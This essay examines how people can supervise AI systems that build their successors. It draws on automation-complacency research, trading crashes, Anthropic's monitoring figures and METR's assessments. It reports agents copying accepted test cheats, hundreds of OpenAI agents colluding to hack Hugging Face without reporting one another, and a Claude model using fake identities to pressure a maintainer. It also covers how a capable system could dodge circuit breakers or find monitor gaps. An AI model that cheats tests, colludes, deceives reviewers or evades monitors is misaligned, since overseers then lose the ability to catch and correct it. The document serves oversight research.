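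The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid also cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues, in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a rival model from OpenAI. People therefore cannot assume that one developer's models will resist cheating in every setting, or that a successor will resist it because its predecessor did.

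The most hopeful result in the table for succession is that most of the effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes. But a real successor could also inherit its predecessor's code, test results and training data, all of which might contain accepted cheats. Vaid did not retrain any models and leaves open whether a cheat that enters a training set causes lasting misalignment.

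### The chain that nobody has tested

These experiments cover one or two steps of inheritance. Sonnet 5's training of an early Opus 4.8 came closest to real succession, but people set the task and supplied the audit. No published experiment tracks a fault through many generations of frontier models in which each model built the next.

Such an experiment could begin with a model that has a mild fault researchers know how to measure. That model would build the next with as little human help as possible, and so on for perhaps ten generations. A second chain would start without the fault, to show which problems arise by themselves. In a third, people would check each model before it started work on the next, so that researchers could measure how much the checks helped.

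These experiments need to run for several generations because a small change is easy to miss in one. If a model cheats on 20 per cent of tasks and each successor cheats a tenth more often than the last, the first successor will cheat on 22 per cent, a difference that a small test could not reliably detect. The tenth will cheat on about 52 per cent. If each successor instead cheats half as often as the last, the tenth will cheat on about 0.02 per cent.

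Detecting rare faults would take a much longer experiment. If each succession had a 1 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault, 300 in a row would still have about a 5 per cent chance of introducing none, so a developer would need roughly 300 fault-free successions to rule out that rate with 95 per cent confidence. No company trains that many frontier models, so the 0.99 in the earlier compounding calculation will probably remain an assumption.

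Researchers could feasibly run experiments on many successive generations of small models, which AI agents can already train with little help. Such experiments could show which ordinary faults fade over the generations and which build up, and whether changing the base model or adding human checks makes a difference. The results would be less informative about a superintelligence, because small models are much less able to recognise a test, conceal a fault or redesign how their successors learn.

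## Studies of people who supervise automated systems

Human checks between successors can only be as good as the people who do them. Long before modern AI, researchers were studying people who supervise machines, mostly in cockpits, control rooms and hospitals.

### The work that automation leaves to people

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that engineers automate the parts of a job they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. In a chemical plant or an aircraft, that usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. As the system becomes more reliable, operators step in less often and are less practised when they do.

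An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. An experienced operator who has only watched for months may have become a novice again. Operators also take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. They may not know the state of the plant at that point. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who arrived up to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

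Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the system for them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge found a more serious irony in asking operators to check a computer's decisions. A company installs the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can follow. The operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls checking the decisions "an impossible task". Christiano's point that checking is easier than producing holds for a plant where the operator can read a temperature gauge, but people have no comparable measurement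 for checking a successor's design.

Some of Bainbridge's remedies would suit an AI company. Operators could run the process by hand for a short time each shift, and researchers could similarly run some experiments without AI. Designers could make the computer decide by methods, and at a speed, that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. They could also make failures obvious, because an automatic system may hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. Simulators can prepare people for known emergencies, but they can't simulate faults that nobody has thought of. For failures that take only seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and failure would be unacceptable, she thought people should not build the process.

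The supervisors of Bainbridge's time were former manual operators, and she also worried that the next generation would lack their skills. AI companies are in a similar position, since many of their reviewers learned by writing code themselves. If several successor systems arrived within two years, most of these reviewers would still work there, but their experience might be with methods that the latest system no longer used.

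Skills can fade quickly once people start working with automation. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, a company that expects its researchers to take over from AI in an emergency would have to keep them in practice from the start.

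### Complacency and automation bias

Psychologists use "automation complacency" to mean checking an automated system too little because it usually works, which leads people to miss failures that the system did not report. "Automation bias" means giving the system's advice too much weight compared with other evidence, which leads people to follow bad recommendations.

In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engines. People caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82 per cent when it kept changing. People who only had to monitor did not become complacent in this way, so the problem came partly from having other work, which researchers who supervise AI agents between meetings also have.

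People are also more likely to miss a fault when faults are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for target objects in cluttered images, much as baggage screeners do. Participants missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. If each successor system makes fewer mistakes than the last, its reviewers will probably miss a larger share of those that remain.

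A 2012 review of automation bias by Kate Goddard and colleagues pooled studies of computer advice to doctors and others, and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. The effect can be far larger, as in a 2023 experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
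|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Expertise helped, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that complacency affects both experts and novices, and that practice alone does not overcome it. They also concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias.

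People can improve on a machine's judgement if they know things it doesn't. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. Most of these experiments measured ordinary accuracy, and a supervisor who sometimes spoils a good decision may be worth having if they also prevent a catastrophe. But these results give little reason to expect that a person's corrections would improve a superintelligence's work.

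### Rules that assume a capable supervisor

Lawmakers often respond to concerns about automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials be free to overrule an algorithm, and others demanded that human involvement be meaningful. Green found that people generally could not do what the policies expected of them. The policies could also do harm, because an official's approval makes a faulty algorithm look safe and shifts the blame to the official.

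Green therefore wanted the burden of proof to fall on the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that people could oversee it as proposed before putting it to use. For a self-improving system, this would mean that the company tests the reviewers as well as the model before relying on either.

Gaube and colleagues offer a framework for human oversight that came out of a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany. They wrote it partly in response to the EU's rule on human oversight. They accept that oversight can create an illusion of control when people have responsibility but no power to prevent harm. They consider oversight effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person present is not enough. They also provide a template for organisations to record who watches what, with which tools and how much time, and who may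 intervene.

The framework describes three ways a supervisor can be effective, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI reaches its limits. In error detection, the person recognises a bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person and the AI do better together than either would alone. With a superintelligence, most handovers would be impossible because nobody could continue its work, though people could still switch to a simpler system. Synergy looks unlikely given Vaccaro's results. Error detection could still work for faults that are easy to recognise, so designs that make more faults recognisable would help supervisors most.

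How supervisors divide their attention also matters. Faas and colleagues gave specialists in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check all 82 and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred strategies such as learning where the AI was weak and concentrating on borderline cases. This is sensible when a marking system's weaknesses don't change. But reviewers of a self-improving system would have to learn the weaknesses of each successor, and a misaligned system might put its faults where reviewers had stopped looking.

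### Misjudging AI's work and its help

Developers often train models to give answers that people rate highly, so a model can learn to exploit weaknesses in human judgement. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training makes errors harder to catch. Computing students had ten minutes to decide whether a program written by a model was correct. They accepted 29.6 per cent of wrong programs from the model before it was trained this way and 47.9 per cent afterwards. Other participants had three minutes to judge a model's answers about a long text. They accepted 41 per cent of wrong answers before one form of the training and 65.1 per cent after it.

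The models' answers were hardly more accurate than before. The students were no less careful with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But those programs were harder to read and often passed the few simple tests the students had time to write.

It is doubtful that these results apply to ordinary training on approval. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, report that major bugs in the code made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They corrected one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. The human errors are still informative, because a company could have bugs in its own training code. Its reviewers would then face a model that had learned to pass their checks, and they might be misled even if they tried harder.

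People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 programmers through 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed.

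METR (2026), which ran the original trial, followed it up with newer tools and 57 programmers. Tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for programmers who had taken part before and 4 per cent less for newcomers. Either result could be due to chance, and METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. It thinks AI probably did speed people up by early 2026. The slowdown in the original trial therefore applies to early-2025 tools, but people also misjudged how AI affected their speed, and better tools do not obviously correct that.

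In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they remembered the earlier trial. METR closely examined the answers of seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

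Forecasts of automated AI research rely partly on such reports from company staff, and the same weakness could affect supervision. Programmers who had just finished the work were wrong even about the direction of the effect, so a company may learn very little by asking its reviewers whether AI tools help them catch faults. It would learn more by planting known faults and counting how many the reviewers find.

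### What users of coding agents approve

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people supervise Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, in everyday use rather than in an experiment. By default, users had to approve each action, but they could let the agent act without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let it do so in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

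Anthropic interprets the difference between new and experienced users as a change in how they supervise. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. A more worrying interpretation is that people stop checking as their trust grows. The Decoder emphasised that experienced users do not intervene much more often than new users, and that more than 90 per cent of experienced users' turns still run without interruption.

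In 32 per cent of interruptions the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were paying attention to whether the job was going well, which does not show whether they would notice an action that could do serious harm. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that software is unusually easy to test. Selective supervision might not work as well where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

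Later evidence points to a lapse of attention, at least for single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and each saw one request replaced by a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, much as Bainbridge would have predicted.

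An automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. It missed only 6 that the testers had caught. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89 to about 89.6 per cent and interrupted people all day. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most approval requests with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers might also have been more careful if their own projects had been at stake.

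People were far more critical of Claude's plans, rejecting 39 per cent. A plan is easier to disagree with than a routine command, so the two rates aren't directly comparable as measures of vigilance. Still, they suggest that people supervise better when they make a few decisions about direction than when they make hundreds about details. At an AI company, that would favour carefully reviewing a successor's design and permissions over having a person approve each of its actions.

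The classifier could handle the clicks, but it is another AI model and has blind spots of its own. Apollo Research wrote attacks on it, and it still missed 7 per cent of them after Anthropic strengthened it in response. A superintelligence trying to get past the classifier would need to find only one attack that it misses.

### When trading programs outran people

Automated systems in financial markets have already acted faster than their supervisors could think. On 6 May 2010, during the flash crash, a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the events in a joint report.

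The program started at 2:32 p.m. It sold at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This increased the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, those firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but together ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

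Futures prices fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, then began to recover. The disorder had already spread to shares, where more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below the shares' values moments earlier, some at a penny. Exchanges later cancelled those trades.

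Knight Capital, a US trading firm, had no such safeguard on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., old code on that server kept sending orders because it did not register that earlier ones had been filled. Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost over $460 million.

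Knight's staff had the power to stop the trading and some warning of the problem. An internal system sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody had set these up as alerts and staff did not generally read them. The firm's main tool for monitoring risk also depended on a person watching it. While trying to fix the problem, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and the old code began sending orders from those too. A supervisor who intervenes without understanding the fault can make it worse, which is a good reason to stop a system before trying to repair it.

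After the flash crash, US regulators expanded the use of circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when prices move too far. Trading in a single share now pauses if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds, and the whole stock market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent in a day. The market-wide halt was triggered on four days in March 2020. These rules closely match Bainbridge's advice on fast failures. They automate the first response, which people are too slow to provide, and give people time to decide what happens next.

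Market circuit breakers work because a price is a single number that everyone can see, and because trading programs don't plan to avoid a halt. Human traders can plan to avoid one, and China suspended a market-wide circuit breaker within days of introducing it in January 2016, after investors apparently rushed to sell before trading was halted. A superintelligence that wanted to avoid a halt could go further, by keeping every measured quantity just inside its limit or by finishing what mattered to it before triggering the halt.

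AI developers could still set automatic limits on computing power, network traffic or the number of running copies, and these would help against runaway errors like Knight's. But once a copy of a model has left the developer's computers, nobody can cancel it the way exchanges canceled the worst trades of the flash crash. The five-second pause worked because buyers who understood the market came back when it ended, whereas people who halted a superintelligence would have more time to think but might be no closer to understanding it.

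## What AI companies' own figures and incidents show

The first people to supervise a self-improving system will probably work at an AI company, where staff already supervise AI agents that help build the next model. Outsiders rarely see this supervision, so the public relies on figures the companies choose to release, a few assessments by people the companies have let in, and accounts of incidents. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures, so outsiders know more about its supervision than about its rivals', but publishing more doesn't mean it supervises better or worse than they do.

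### Who writes the code and who checks it

In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase. Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The 80 per cent figure counts lines that Anthropic could attribute to Claude. It is probably a little low, because the attribution has gaps and some of the remaining lines were generated automatically rather than written by people.

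Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer since 2024 almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and ignores quality. But reviewers have to read code regardless of its quality, so their workload grows with the quantity. Someone who spent an hour a day reviewing code in 2024 would now need eight hours a day to read the same share of the code at the same speed.

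Human review has become a bottleneck. Anthropic tested its automated Claude reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat website. The checks in place at the time had missed all of those bugs, so catching a third of them is a real gain.

But the essay describes these bugs as mistakes that Anthropic's engineers had missed in their own code, and Claude may do worse at reviewing code from another copy of Claude. The bugs were also presumably accidents. A model planting a flaw on purpose would choose a kind that the reviewer tends to miss, and the reviewer missed about two-thirds of these bugs. The essay also gives no count of false alarms, so it is unclear how much human time the reviewer saves.

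Anthropic also reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 per cent in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A separate instance of Claude judged each session, counting it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. The rate would rise if Claude made fewer mistakes or if engineers noticed fewer of them. Users of Claude Code readily approve dangerous commands, so a company should find out how much of the rise comes from inattention, for example by planting faults in some sessions.

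Anthropic also measured how well Claude judges what to do next in research. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do. A second Claude, which could see how the session had ended, rated Claude Opus 4.5's choice better than the researcher's 51 per cent of the time, and the later Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the time.

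In another 127 moments, where the researcher's next step had been good, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. On those figures, Mythos Preview would beat people overall only if people took a wrong turn in more than about two-thirds of such moments. People therefore still had something to contribute in April 2026, but researchers do not know at the time which of their decisions are wrong turns.

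The essay also quotes employees, one of whom had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are only two people, but their remarks resemble Bainbridge's account of operators who lose their feel for a process they no longer run by hand.

### Measuring automation, monitoring and compute

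In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people and monitors oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. It gave Anthropic's figures for each.

The research group Epoch AI has a scale for how much of a task AI does, from AL0, where it plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction, and people only supervise. Claude worked at AL4 on about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It collaborated with people (AL3) or worked at a higher level on more than 90 per cent of the work. None of the work had reached AL5.

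The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic produced these figures. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

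Claude's part in the rating means that a shared error could affect both steps, though it does not make the 26 per cent wrong. For example, the records might describe at length what an agent did and barely mention a conversation in which a researcher talked the team out of a bad idea. Both copies of Claude would then underestimate the human contribution. Anthropic could check this by having people rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

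The second measurement shows that people do little of the monitoring themselves. About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most heavily used internal platform alone. According to IT之家, one automated system checks actions before the agents carry them out. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A second system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which people read about 50.

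People read 50 of the 100,000 transcripts flagged each week, or one in 2,000. If each took ten minutes, reading them all would take nearly 17,000 hours a week, the work of more than 400 full-time reviewers. Whether a person sees a serious case therefore depends almost entirely on how well the automated systems choose those 50. Many of the other flags are probably trivial, but if the systems ranked a serious case sixtieth, nobody would read it.

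The share of actions blocked is hard to interpret by itself, because it would be low if the agents behaved well or if the monitor missed many dangerous actions. If all 21,000 blocked actions were dangerous, a monitor that catches 90 per cent of dangerous actions would have missed about 2,300 others, while one that catches half would have missed 21,000. Anthropic also reports 100 per cent coverage, which means that every agent's actions pass through a monitor, not that the monitor recognises the dangerous ones.

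*Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the September figures, lists what outsiders would need in order to verify each figure.

| Measurement | Anthropic's figure | What outsiders would need |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and development led by Claude | 26% in August 2026 | A common method, and a check of the AI rater by a third party or another company's model |
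| Agents' actions blocked | 0.002% in August 2026 | The monitor's success rate on known misbehaviour, and independent red-teaming |
| AI research compute spent on safety | 6% from 13 to 20 July 2026 | The definitions of the categories, and a rerun of the automated sorting on a random sample |

OpenAI let METR, an outside group, run a pilot exercise similar to the red-teaming in the second row. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that METR found several gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the gaps that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim. In October, OpenAI also wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

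In the single week Anthropic's figures cover, safety research used 6 per cent of the computing power that went to AI research and development, and 12 per cent of the portion used for AI-led work. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a leading model, so the share does not measure the company's whole safety effort. The share also depends on what counts as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably could count as safety work or as product improvement, and reclassifying one large project could double or halve the figure.

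Nobody outside the company has confirmed the compute split. METR had planned to check it during a long visit to Anthropic that autumn, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look yet published at how much AI is speeding up AI development. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. It did not ask for or receive permission to try the company's unreleased models.

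Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true speedup was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, not the open-ended judgement that supervisors would most like people to keep.

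Part of the estimate comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly scores on this index rose before and after October 2025. The table lists the result alongside other measures of the speedup from Bot Mutiny and from Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
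| Anthropic's index, other reasonable ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| One indicator in a private Anthropic report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 |
| How much the best internal model speeds up their own work, according to staff | About 12 |

If 1.9 is right, Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. But the 95 per cent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The second row of the table shows how much the estimate also varies with the method, and METR said that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The lowest alternative estimate would mean that the pace had barely changed. METR suggested that the figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

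The evidence for a lasting acceleration comes partly from models that Anthropic never released. Mowshowitz notes that, from public models alone, someone could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace had not otherwise changed. The unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain, so outsiders who follow only public releases could miss an acceleration that people inside the company can already see.

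Anthropic's staff gave their estimate of 12 through emoji reactions to informal Slack polls, which METR treats as very loose evidence. By Amdahl's law, the estimates of 12 and 1.9 could both be true if about half of the development process, such as waiting for training runs, had not sped up.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. If so, a company running at 1.9 times its old pace would have reached only about 1.2 times without the extra help from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks that causes other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

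METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". Whether AI still needs that help matters more for supervisors than the pace. People who take part in every important step may notice faults that their checks aren't designed to find, and they lose that chance once they no longer take part.

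Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Those details could have helped settle the dispute over whether a shortage of compute will slow recursive self-improvement.

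Anthropic's reason is plausible, because explaining exactly how a company doubled its pace would help its rivals do the same. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. But the same reasoning would justify hiding evidence that would alarm the public, and readers cannot tell which kind of information was redacted. Mowshowitz backs a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the whole assessment.

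METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR found that, with a few exceptions it pointed out, nothing the companies had redacted was important to its conclusions. The later visit went deeper into one company's methods, where commercial secrets are more valuable. Companies may be more willing to make public evidence about how their agents behave than about how fast their research is moving.

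METR also depends on companies for access, and it acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. These disclosures are reassuring about METR's honesty, but they also show that AI companies would want to hire most people who have the skills for such an assessment.

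### A warning level that Anthropic may already have passed

Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI development. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, that version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

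The public report could leave the wrong impression even if every statement in it were true. A reader would probably have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean that the figure was still some way below 2, but the private report suggests that Anthropic did not know whether it was above or below 2.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed the early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that they appeared to have crossed it. Models can cross the threshold and still pose a low risk, because a warning threshold is meant to be reached before the danger.

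METR published this review on 5 November, 113 days after the date it concerned. At 1.9 times its earlier pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it previously made in about seven months. A warning published this late may describe a model the company has already replaced.

The evidence behind Anthropic's own judgement was also getting weaker. METR (2026) concluded in May that the company's first risk report, from February, did not adequately support its claims about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey that METR criticised for its small sample and for the breadth and framing of its questions. By August, Anthropic's best tests of the relevant abilities had become too easy to distinguish one model from the next, as a security blogger notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and the company was less confident that the risk was low.

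### The breach of Hugging Face

In 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but hundreds of them communicated through an unauthorised message board and spent several days hacking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

OpenAI later let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one working for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. After six days on site, they published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that explains the case, the investigators had data on 1,206 agents, and about 700 transcripts contained evidence that the agent had taken part in the attack. At least 20 agents reasoned about whether they should take part in it or in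 other cheating. Three considered warning a person, but the investigators found no evidence that any of them tried.

The case is relevant to the dispute between Drexler, who considers collusion among AI systems fragile, and Yudkowsky, who expects capable systems to find ways to cooperate. Although these agents were far below superintelligence, InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that together they pursued goals they could not have achieved alone. None of the agents reported the others, which matters for any company that relies on its agents to do so.

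However, the 1,206 agents were not 1,206 independent tests of honesty, because they could read one another's messages. In Vaid's experiments, agents cheated far more often after seeing another agent's cheating accepted. One early message might have swayed hundreds of agents, and a different one might have led many of them to refuse. A company therefore cannot use this case to estimate how often a single agent would stay silent.

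No agent raised the alarm, so people and automatic monitors had to notice the attack themselves, and they did not stop it in its first hours. An attack that lasts for days leaves more time to respond than the flash crash did, when prices collapsed within minutes. But the extra time helps only if somebody is watching and has the authority to shut the test down.

The investigation was also a small test of using AI to help people supervise AI. Reading 1,206 transcripts at half an hour each would take about 600 hours, and three people working ten-hour days for six days have only 180. AI investigators helped cover the rest but left out some of the evidence. People who rely on an AI to summarize what other AIs did will miss whatever it leaves out, whether by mistake or deliberately.

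Reading a random sample of the original records in full is a partial remedy. If 5 per cent of transcripts contained a kind of misbehaviour, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But only three agents considered warning a person. If each did so in a separate transcript, a sample of the same size would have about a 14 per cent chance of including any of the three. Random reading can expose a common omission, but finding the rarest evidence, which may be the most important, still depends on a careful search of all the records.

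OpenAI also published its own account of the breach, which described steps to strengthen alignment, training, supervision, infrastructure and incident response. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found that the account mostly confirmed what was already known and contained little reflection on how the company made decisions. He learned far more from the outside investigators. According to Park, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the breach in September as one of two reasons for slowing the development of AI.

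### A test that reached a real person

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its safeguards against cyberattacks off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. Bot Mutiny reports that the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

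The institute published its analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in October, about three months later. It had replayed the scenario to find out why the model behaved this way. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often, so mistaking the target for part of the test does not seem to explain the attacks. When the institute asked the model separately whether such an attack would be harmful, it often said yes. A supervisor therefore cannot rely on a model's answers about right and wrong to predict what it will do during a task.

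The model pressured a human reviewer, and companies rely on the same kind of check when they ask people to approve AI-written code. Sterz and colleagues list self-control as one of the conditions for effective supervision, and a maintainer who believes that several impatient users are waiting for a change may find it harder to refuse. A company could protect its reviewers by making sure they always know whether they are dealing with a person or an AI, but this maintainer worked for neither the institute nor Anthropic.

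Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its October assessment. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone therefore doesn't show whether their behaviour improved or they only became better at recognising the scenario.

### A release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In late September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the plan. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

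OpenAI's own testers found the problem before the release, and the company called off a launch scheduled for the following month. This is only one case, but it shows that a company under commercial pressure can act on a bad test result. OpenAI has since said that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

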